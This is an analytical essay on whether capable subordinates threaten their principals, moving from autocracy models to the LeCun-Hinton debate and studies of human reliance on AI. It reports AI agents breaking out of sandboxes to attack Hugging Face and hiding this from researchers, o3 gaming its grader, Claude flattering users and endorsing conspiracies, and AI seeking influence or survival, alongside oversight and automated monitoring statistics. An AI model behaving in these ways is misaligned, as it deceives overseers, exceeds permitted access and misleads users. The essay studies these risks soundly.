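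The NKVD, the Soviet ministry that ran the secret police, seems to fit too. Petrov's *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953* (2001) collects the biographies of its leaders. In July 1934, 39 of the 96 leaders (41%) had only primary schooling, which in the Soviet system meant fewer than seven years. The share was 43% in September 1938, near the end of the Great Terror. Petrov concludes that Stalin entrusted mass arrests and executions to half-literate men, and that the service valued experience and devotion more than education.

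But these leaders had more schooling than the people under them. In July 1935, 75% of the security service's operational staff had only primary schooling. If the service had promoted people for their ignorance, its leaders would probably have had less schooling than their staff.

The leaders' schooling also rose sharply after Lavrenty Beria took over the NKVD in late 1938. By July 1939 only 19% had stopped at primary school, and the share with at least some higher education had risen from 10% to 38%. These figures can't test the model if both low schooling in 1934 and high schooling in 1939 count as evidence for it. A supporter could explain the rise by saying that Stalin felt safer by 1939 and could risk appointing abler men.

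Schooling may not measure the right ability. Petrov found that the leaders with the longest police experience tended to have the least education. Some of the educated newcomers, who had trained for only a month, could not do the job, and experienced men with little schooling replaced them. A lack of schooling did not reassure Stalin for long, either. The regime arrested 241 of the 322 people who held these posts between July 1934 and September 1938.

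China provides better evidence, because researchers could compare the officials who lost their posts with those who kept them. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) summarises a study by Bai and Zhou of the Communist Party's Central Committee during the Cultural Revolution. The study found that Mao replaced competent members with mediocre ones, and that members with more education or higher military rank were less likely to stay. But high-ranking soldiers had troops and friends as well as ability, so Mao may have removed them because they had power of their own, rather than because they could recognise his weakness. The Cultural Revolution was also hostile to educated people in general.

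### Servants who can work for someone else

Egorov and Sonin's vizier is dangerous because of one skill, telling a strong enemy from a weak one. An engineer who was brilliant at building canals but hopeless at politics would not threaten the queen. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) gives her a reason to worry about the engineer too. In each period of its model, a subordinate decides how loyal to be, and his loyalty affects whether the dictator survives. If the dictator falls, the subordinate loses his job, but the next ruler may hire him.

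Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates are more loyal because they depend on their current ruler, whereas a good engineer, for example, can expect any ruler to want him. Dictators who care about economic performance therefore hire abler people but lose power sooner. Long reigns need not bring better economic results, because dictators who care more about the future stay in power longer by hiring less able people.

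This servant wants a good job and has no wish to rule or to overthrow anyone, but he won't go to any trouble to save a ruler when he can work for another. Removing his alternatives would make him more loyal without making him less able, which is roughly what rulers hoped for when they appointed slaves and eunuchs.

### Servants who want the throne

In the models so far, somebody else overthrows the ruler. In Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja's model, *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, the servant may do it himself. They assume that he wants power and the income that goes with it. Their main results are in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), the programme of a January conference session. A competent servant brings the ruler more income but is more dangerous. He is a greater threat in a coup, and he has more to gain from one because he would be better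 at preventing the next coup once in charge.

A ruler can pay an able agent to stay loyal, but an incompetent ruler may have to pay more than the agent would bring in. Gehlbach illustrates this with Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular deputy and often served as his own minister of defence. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability. Stalin's right-hand man was Vyacheslav Molotov, who was no fool but was a lesser strategist and speaker than Trotsky. Abler rulers can appoint abler deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach picked these examples to suit the theory, but work by Besley and colleagues provides some independent support. According to Dessein and Garicano, it found that more competent politicians choose more competent followers because they have less reason to fear being replaced by them.

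In this model, a weak ruler has the most to gain from an able servant but can least safely hire one. By this reasoning, Wiener's dull Roman should never have taken a brilliant Greek into his household.

Yet Romans bought clever slaves without much fear of losing their estates to them, probably because the law and other slave owners would have defended the owner. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that the problem they study arises when no third party is strong enough, and interested enough, to uphold the principal's position. They add that a dictator may treat resignation as a betrayal punishable by death, so a coup can be an unhappy servant's only way out. Making it safe to resign would remove that motive for a coup, though not the ambition to rule.

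### Rulers who cannot manage without ability

A ruler has no use for a mediocre servant if the servant's failure would get her killed. *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, models threats that would destroy the whole regime. The ruler and her lieutenant have different kinds of skill, such as fighting foreign armies and finding enemies at home, and each threat calls for one or the other. Someone with low skill can deal with a weak threat, but a strong threat requires high skill. Nobody knows how good a new lieutenant is until he has faced his first threat.

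A ruler in this position always prefers an able lieutenant and purges a lieutenant as soon as he proves mediocre. An able one becomes dangerous later, because each threat he overcomes wins him followers, a reputation and a better knowledge of her weaknesses. At first he can't challenge her, but eventually he is certain to win if he does. In between, neither knows who is stronger, and that uncertainty can lead to civil war.

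This lieutenant would like to be ruler himself, but he also wants the regime to survive, and he may need the ruler's skill to deal with the next threat. If each needs the other enough, they can work together indefinitely, even when he has the power to overthrow her. So Shih and colleagues' answer to an able servant is for the ruler to be good at something he isn't, rather than to make him less able.

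That works only if the threat would destroy the servant too. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, the political scientist Jack Paine points out that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to put down an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Paine concludes that rulers can count on a competent army only against radical movements that threaten everyone at the top. Under a milder threat, an able general is in the same position as Zakharov's engineer.

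### What competition does to the trade-off

A principal can keep control by limiting an agent's capability only if the limit reduces the ability that makes disloyalty worthwhile and a less able agent can still do the work well enough. In Egorov and Sonin's model these conditions conflict, because the vizier's job is to spot danger, and the same ability makes him dangerous. For Zakharov's engineer, limiting ability is a clumsy method, because the risk comes from the other rulers who would hire him.

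Competition between principals makes this harder. It gives the agent someone to defect to. The queen's vizier would have nothing to sell if she had no enemy. It also puts a principal at a disadvantage if her agents are worse than her rivals'. An AI company that held back its models' abilities to keep control of them would face that disadvantage against any company that didn't.

Which effect is stronger depends on how the agent is likely to be disloyal. A leader who fears that a subordinate will turn against her avoids able people until outside competition forces her to hire them. Dessein and Garicano studied leaders who fear desertion instead. In their model, two teams compete in an election in which the losers get nothing. A talented follower with good prospects elsewhere leaves when the polls turn bad, while a less talented one stays because he has nowhere better to go. Senior members of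 Newt Gingrich's presidential campaign left in this way in June 2011.

In this model, a leader gains more from choosing loyal followers over talented ones when the race is closer or there are more teams. If one side is far ahead, both leaders choose talent. The one in front has little reason to expect desertions, and the one behind will lose anyway if the news is bad, so he might as well gamble on good news. Even in a close race, talent has another advantage, because a strong team may discourage its rivals so much that their talented followers leave first.

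A leader can also make loyalty easier to secure without choosing less able subordinates. Dessein and Garicano suggest that a leader who stands by followers after a defeat gives talented ones a reason to stay for the next campaign. Shih and colleagues find that rulers have less reason to purge able lieutenants if the loser of a power struggle can expect a comfortable retirement, and they suggest that Deng Xiaoping's generous pensions for senior officials helped keep Chinese politics stable. Subordinates will find it hard to believe such promises from a ruler who has already killed her rivals.

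Shih and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein had put incompetent loyalists in crucial positions, and that his government and army collapsed within three weeks of the American-led invasion in March 2003. The invaders would probably have won against competent generals too, and no Iraqi officer had managed to overthrow him in more than twenty years in power.

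## Obedient staff or a mother and her baby: two readings of the same history

Unlike Saddam Hussein, most company directors and elected ministers today hire the ablest people they can get, and don't expect those people to overthrow them. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks people could employ clever machines just as calmly. Geoffrey Hinton thinks human experience offers only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks.

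### The cleverest person in the office

LeCun made his case on social media while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. In another post, quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he accepted that AI will one day be more intelligent than people in every domain, but denied that this would put it in charge. He argued that people climb hierarchies because of a drive to dominate, which has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". Engineers would leave that drive out and build a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member" that takes its goals from people.

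LeCun also wrote that evolution had hardwired humans for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would simply have the drive to submit. Some readers thought this resembled old justifications of slavery. He answered that hierarchies obviously exist in human societies, but this doesn't make any of them natural or preordained. Like Aristotle's natural slave, his assistant would be content to take orders, but it would have a much better mind than its master.

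His argument combines a claim about people with a promise about machines. Researchers can check part of the claim about people because Sweden gave nearly all its young men the same test for decades.

### Test scores of Swedish bosses

Swedish men took a reasoning test at about eighteen, when they enlisted for military service, and a psychologist rated how well they would cope with stress and lead others. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results of more than a million men with records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in about the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability, and in about the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height. But a great many managers who never ran a large company scored higher on that combination.

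If this man had ten senior colleagues picked at random from the population, the chance that at least one had outscored him would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Real senior colleagues are more able than the average man, so the true figure must be higher. LeCun is right that people routinely command others who are cleverer than themselves.

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same test in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), which covers politicians in Sweden's 290 municipalities and its 349-seat parliament. On a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of about 5, members of parliament averaged between 6 and 7. Politicians also tended to outscore their own brothers, so family background can't fully explain their success. But doctors scored higher than members of parliament, who pass the laws that doctors work under.

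These leaders were above average, so intelligence does seem to help people rise. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples from 96 sources and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.21, or 0.27 after a correction for the narrow range of intelligence among the people studied. The corrected figure means that differences in intelligence account for only about 7% of the differences in leadership. An earlier review had put the correlation at about 0.5.

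All three studies count against the fifth premise of Wiener's argument, that a clever servant who is no longer subservient ends up directing his master. In Sweden, many men were cleverer than their bosses and never replaced them. The studies don't test the third premise, that intelligence makes a servant less obedient, because they didn't measure how obedient the cleverer men were. They also didn't measure anyone's drive to dominate, so they don't test LeCun's claim that this drive is unrelated to intelligence.

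The studies also record who held a position, which is closer to formal than to real authority. A chief executive who approves whatever his analysts propose still appears in the Swedish data as the man in charge. Aghion and Tirole's manager would have counted as a subordinate, even though he determined 72% of his owner's decisions.

The capability gaps in these studies are also small compared with the one that worries Hinton. On the usual IQ scale, the top 17% starts at about 114 and the top one in a thousand at about 146. A boss at 114 can probably follow the reasoning of an analyst at 146 if she explains it patiently, and may know more than she does about customers or the law. No company has ever employed a person as far above its chief executive as the chief executive is above a small child. This limits what the figures can show about the sixth premise, that machines will be in the Greek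 slave's position.

### Who controls whom in the nursery

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton compared AI to a mother and people to her baby. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as calling a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of control by the less intelligent party. He argued that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so people can't expect to dominate it and developers should instead give it something like maternal instincts. He expected most AIs with those instincts to keep them even if they could remove them, because "they don't want us to die".

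If Hinton means any gap in intelligence, the Swedish bosses refute his claim. It is more plausible if he means a very large gap. But a baby doesn't control its mother the way a boss controls his staff. It has great influence over her and can get her out of bed four times a night, but she still decides what it eats, when it sees a doctor and what it may play with. If she is a good mother, she often overrules it. She has nearly all the real authority, and the baby is safe because of congruence, since what she wants is nearly always good for it, and not because it controls her. Sparrow's objection that the pets of kind owners are still pets could also apply to the baby of a kind mother.

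Hinton seems to accept some of this. In a September 2026 interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said that a very benevolent superintelligent AI would push people aside only when its mission required it. But he added that an AI so much smarter than people would often take control, because "that's the way to get stuff done". His proposal is therefore better understood as a way for people to be safe without being in charge.

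A mother's care is also less automatic than the comparison suggests. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect. Poor families in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe left huge numbers of infants at foundling homes, where many died. Babies also rely on the law and on fathers, grandmothers and neighbours, who can step in because they are as capable as the mother.

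### LeCun's reply and the arguments of 2026

In a LinkedIn reply quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, LeCun called Hinton's proposal "a simplified version" of objective-driven AI, an approach he had advocated for years. Designers would hardwire such a system to pursue only the objectives people gave it, within guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include subservience, empathy and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared the guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals. He noted that people also protect helpless creatures of other species, as a side effect of their instinct to care for their young.

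So both men want to build the right motives into AI, and they disagree mainly about which ones. LeCun's list includes subservience and empathy, but these can conflict. A mother who obeyed her baby would soon injure it. The list doesn't rank the two guardrails, so somebody still has to decide which takes priority when a person gives an order that will hurt him.

No one has built the machine LeCun has in mind, either. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop a different kind of AI. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as seeing no path to human-level intelligence through language models. Even if his design works, we would learn little from it about the language models companies already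 use.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun gave other reasons not to worry. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also argued that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. These reasons don't support the staff analogy, in which an obedient member of staff should be safe however clever she is. A machine that is harmless only because it isn't clever enough will stop being harmless if it improves.

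Hinton also kept using his comparison. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that he called for maternal instincts again at a New York summit, and that cognitive scientists disputed the idea. On 20 October he spoke at a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby with an obedient assistant, much like the choice between Hinton and LeCun. By then Hinton was less confident that the instinct would last, and EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether it could endure in systems able to rewrite their own code. Bostrom's argument that agents usually try to keep their present goals offers some hope, but a system might still change itself by mistake.

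Both men have commented on an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, closed environments for testing. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were leaky. Hinton agreed that the agents were pursuing a task people had set, since somebody had told them to work out how to exploit a software flaw. But he pointed out that they had also conspired to hide their actions from the researchers.

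Better sandboxes would presumably have helped, as LeCun says. But an employee who broke into another company to finish an assignment, then hid the break-in, would be a serious problem even if he had no wish to become the boss. Making an AI system a good employee would likewise take more than leaving out the drive to dominate.

### A twelve-year-old monarch and her helpers

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used economic theory to defend something close to LeCun's view. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured targets, such as few complaints about the police, at the expense of what people really want. Christiano also thought that some systems would come to seek influence and could eventually take control.

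Hanson treated this as a claim about agency rents, the extra earnings an agent can get because the principal can't see everything he knows and does. Hanson thought it plausible that the principal's losses grow in proportion to the business. If an owner loses a tenth of her business to her agents and it doubles from 100 to 200, she loses 20 instead of 10 but keeps 180 instead of 90. Hanson argued that for Christiano to be right, the losses would have to grow so fast that the owner ended up worse off.

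According to Hanson, economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide information and actions, when results are noisy, when similar replacements are hard to find, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are harder to manage, all else being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the losses they find are modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help running a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter helpers, and suspected the child would do better.

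Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) with a list of child rulers betrayed by their helpers. They included Edward V of England and Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, and that Hanson's conclusion holds only if something similar restrains AI.

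A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that he chose only the cases that ended badly, and suggests comparing how often advisers depose child rulers and adult ones. Equal rates would be some evidence that the gap in wisdom does not matter. Neither Armstrong nor the commenter gives the rates. Even a higher rate for children would be hard to interpret, because a child has had little time to gain allies or soldiers of his own. Richard of Gloucester, for example, could have had more of both than the twelve-year-old Edward V without being clever.

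In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) checked how well the economic models fit the problem. They searched widely and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A model in which everyone is perfectly rational can't show what happens as the agent becomes cleverer than the principal. They also warned that results in this field often depend on small details of a model and so may not carry over to AI.

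Carlier and Davidson didn't explain how they searched, as an editor noted in a comment on the post, and they probably missed some relevant work. The model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani is about advice rather than contracts, but its credulous farm owners do reason worse than their adviser, and how they fare depends on how close his interests are to theirs. Hanson also overlooked Egorov and Sonin's model of the vizier, published eight years before his post, in which abler agents are more dangerous.

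In the comments, Hanson denied having said that the economic literature was strong evidence against Christiano. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different from other agents should have to argue for it. That is a reasonable demand, and the lack of models with a weaker principal partly meets it. But that lack shows only that most of these models were never designed to test whether clever agents are harmful.

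Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents, and he said it did not. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, save them and gradually gain more influence than people have. An owner could get richer every year while her agents' savings grew faster than hers. She would have no reason to complain about any single year's work. Agency models measure the rents an agent can take, but not what he does with them later.

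Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent might do. Carlier and Davidson mention a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and everyone slowly suffocates. Economists could add an unforeseen action like this to a model, but the harm would follow almost directly from that assumption, and we couldn't use the model to estimate how likely people are to overlook such an action.

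### AI systems that manage other AI systems

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes applying agency theory directly to systems in which one AI model divides up a task, gives the parts to other models and combines their answers. The supervising model can't see everything the others have read, because each has its own limited context. It can't work out from their internal numbers how they decide, and it may see only a selective account of their reasoning. If the models also have different goals, the paper argues, the supervisor has the same problem as an employer.

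Their example is a miner whose employer can't tell how hard he works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. A find is worth $2,000 to the employer, while a failure still brings in $500. If she pays no bonus, the miner shirks and her expected profit is $1,000. If she promises him $100 for finding gold, he works hard and her expected profit rises to about $1,433.

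This works because the miner wants money. An AI system has no wage by default, although Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could serve as one. A reward in training serves a similar purpose, but it can teach a model to focus on the grader, as it did with o3. Rauba and colleagues' proposal also doesn't address the gap Carlier and Davidson found, because it doesn't require the supervisor to be less capable than the models it manages, and they could even all be copies of one model.

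### How AI systems differ from staff and mothers

A boss and a mother each have something in common with the people who will use very capable AI or be cared for by it, but both comparisons leave out a lot.

| | Clever staff and their boss | A mother and her baby | AI systems and the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Usually small enough for an explanation | Very large, but closes as the child grows up | Depends on the task, and widens as AI improves |
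| Others who can restrain the subordinate | Courts, rival firms and many equally clever people | Relatives, neighbours and the state | People and other AI systems, but perhaps only AI systems if the gap becomes large |
| Source of motives | Upbringing, pay, ambition and reputation | Evolution, affection and circumstances | Training, which can produce aims nobody chose |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Cheap and exact |
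| Inspection | References, interviews and past work | Other adults can watch her | Developers can repeat tests and read the internal numbers, but struggle to interpret them |
| Replacement | The boss can dismiss them | Another adult can take over | Developers can retrain or withdraw the system while people can manage without it |

LeCun's comparison fits best where the gap in ability is small, as when an experienced programmer reviews code that an AI system has written. LeCun treats the subordinate's character as the main reason the boss is safe, but ordinary bosses don't rely on character alone. If a brilliant accountant steals from her employer, he can hire another accountant to find the missing money, and a court can punish her. A company whose AI systems were far more capable than any person could get comparable help only from other AI systems. Carlier and Davidson note that powerful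 AI systems might enforce agreements on people's behalf, but then people would have to trust the enforcers.

Hinton's comparison allows for a large gap in intelligence, but it depends on a motive that developers don't know how to produce reliably. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, in animals whose young carried their genes. AI developers have had much less time, and a model shares no genes with its users. Unlike evolution, though, developers can choose what they train a model to do.

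The greatest difference between AI systems and human subordinates is that AI systems can be copied, which both helps and harms the people in charge. In Hanson's terms, an AI system is easy to replace with a similar one, so no single copy can demand much for its services. Developers can also put copies of a model through the same temptation thousands of times, or give them different beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. No employer could do this to a job applicant. But copies also share their faults, so a company that uses one model throughout is like a boss whose entire staff is the same person. Copies may also find it easier to coordinate, which Hanson lists among the things that make agents harder to manage. They have more in common than the Mamluks who killed Turanshah, who had only grown up in the same barracks.

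Replacing AI models has worked well so far, since companies regularly withdraw old ones and release new ones. A boss who makes a bad appointment can usually learn from it and hire someone else. Hinton worries that people may not get that chance with AI. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the *Guardian*, according to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Well before any takeover, a company could struggle to replace a faulty model because its staff no longer knew how to do the work and the other models it could buy had learned the same fault from similar training.

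## Decisions people already leave to AI

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day would now be responsible for 4,500, probably too many to read carefully.

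Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do but, unlike Wiener's slave owner, left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so heavy delegation is not a sign that the user knows little about it.

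People may soon leave the planning to AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

### What "under supervision" means

By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). None of the work was fully autonomous, but in about 90% of it Claude at least collaborated, which means it did large chunks under close human direction.

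Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks when measuring how much it relies on AI. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that to check the ratings, outsiders would need to test the model that produced them or compare them with ratings from another company's model.

Most of the moment-to-moment supervision is also automatic. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. According to 박, people reviewed about 50 cases a week, or fewer than one for every four million decisions.

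Engineers also look at what the agents produce, which isn't counted in those 50 reviews. But nobody could watch 30,000 agents in person. The people in charge set the tasks, write the screening rules and judge the results. They have kept the right to stop any agent, but usually depend on software to alert them when they should use it.

Outsiders know even less. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted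 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

A person with a personal agent has no department to monitor it. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's agents, called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

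For these users, supervision can mean approving an action beforehand or finding out about it afterwards. An agent that asks before every email saves its owner little trouble, so she has a reason to let it send them without asking. If she finds a mistake afterwards, she can often return a purchase, but she can't take back an email that someone has read.

### What people do with wrong advice

Three independent research groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), though they may still have judged the results for themselves. Researchers can test whether people follow a system's judgement or their own by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

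In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, and gave them suggested scores that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other forty were wrong. When the suggestion was right, even the least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they scored 20% correctly, and the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Experience gave some protection, but wrong suggestions still misled specialists who could examine the images themselves.

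Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They set puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and secretly instructed an AI assistant to be right on some and wrong on others. Participants chose to consult it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after its mistakes. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy.

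These experiments use far more wrong advice than a good system would normally give. A habit of agreeing with an adviser that is right 99% of the time may serve someone well, even though it could make her look foolish in an experiment designed around the other 1%. But it leaves her with little protection if the system has a fault or an aim she doesn't know about.

In other experiments people trusted AI too little. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading language model. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using only their usual sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 may have gained so little from it because they used it like a search engine or stuck to their first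 diagnosis.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. People who know a subject well are probably better at telling when a machine is wrong. Where the machine is better, people overrule it when it is right. Unlike the informed owner in Aghion and Tirole's model, the people in these experiments could be confident and wrong.

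### Scripts for private life

Laboratory subjects have little at stake, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful forms of reliance in 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if a developer wants to clear a local forest, an assistant could persuade a resident that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft her a public comment that misstates her view.

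By this definition, deferring to a machine is not harmful in itself. A resident who lets an assistant write her comment loses nothing if the comment expresses what she thinks. A driver who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS also loses nothing. Similarly, an agent can direct his principal without harming her.

Since a transcript rarely shows what someone really values, the study mainly counts conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried a severe risk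 of distorted beliefs.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis to send and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In conversations about supposed conspiracies, Claude sometimes answered with "CONFIRMED". When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it more often did so by agreeing with what they already thought than by inventing something new.

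Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in fewer cases. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

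Small errors in the ratings could greatly change such low rates. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and the model could be one level off by rating a conversation moderate when a person would call it mild. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, these mistakes would outnumber all the severe cases of distorted belief it reported. The difference between private life and programming is more reliable, because an error of that size could hardly produce a gap between 8% and 1%.

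Among the conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers often use people's ratings in training, so they may reward models for flattering users as a courtier would. A model that learned to do this could gain influence over its users without wanting power. The risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were giving ratings or users had come to trust AI more.

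### Open and hidden persuasion

Claude's users mostly asked for its opinion, but a system could also try to change their minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so its advantage extended beyond survey answers to what people did.

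Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla got a very different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

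The two results are consistent if people change their minds mainly when they deliberately consider an argument. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula may hardly notice a passing remark about economic policy. But the open conversation was entirely about policy, as well as being more honest than the hidden campaign, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy itself makes persuasion weaker.

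The result still offers some reassurance about a servant who wants to change his master's wishes unnoticed. Open persuasion is also easier to justify, since the listener knows what the chatbot is doing and can end the conversation. But it can still do harm, because most people, unlike Crawford and Sobel's landowner, can't tell how far to discount an argument they can't answer.

A hidden slant might also work better on subjects where people have no opinion yet. People often have one on economic policy, but may have none on which of two pension funds to choose. An assistant could steer that choice without making any argument, by leaving one fund off the list.

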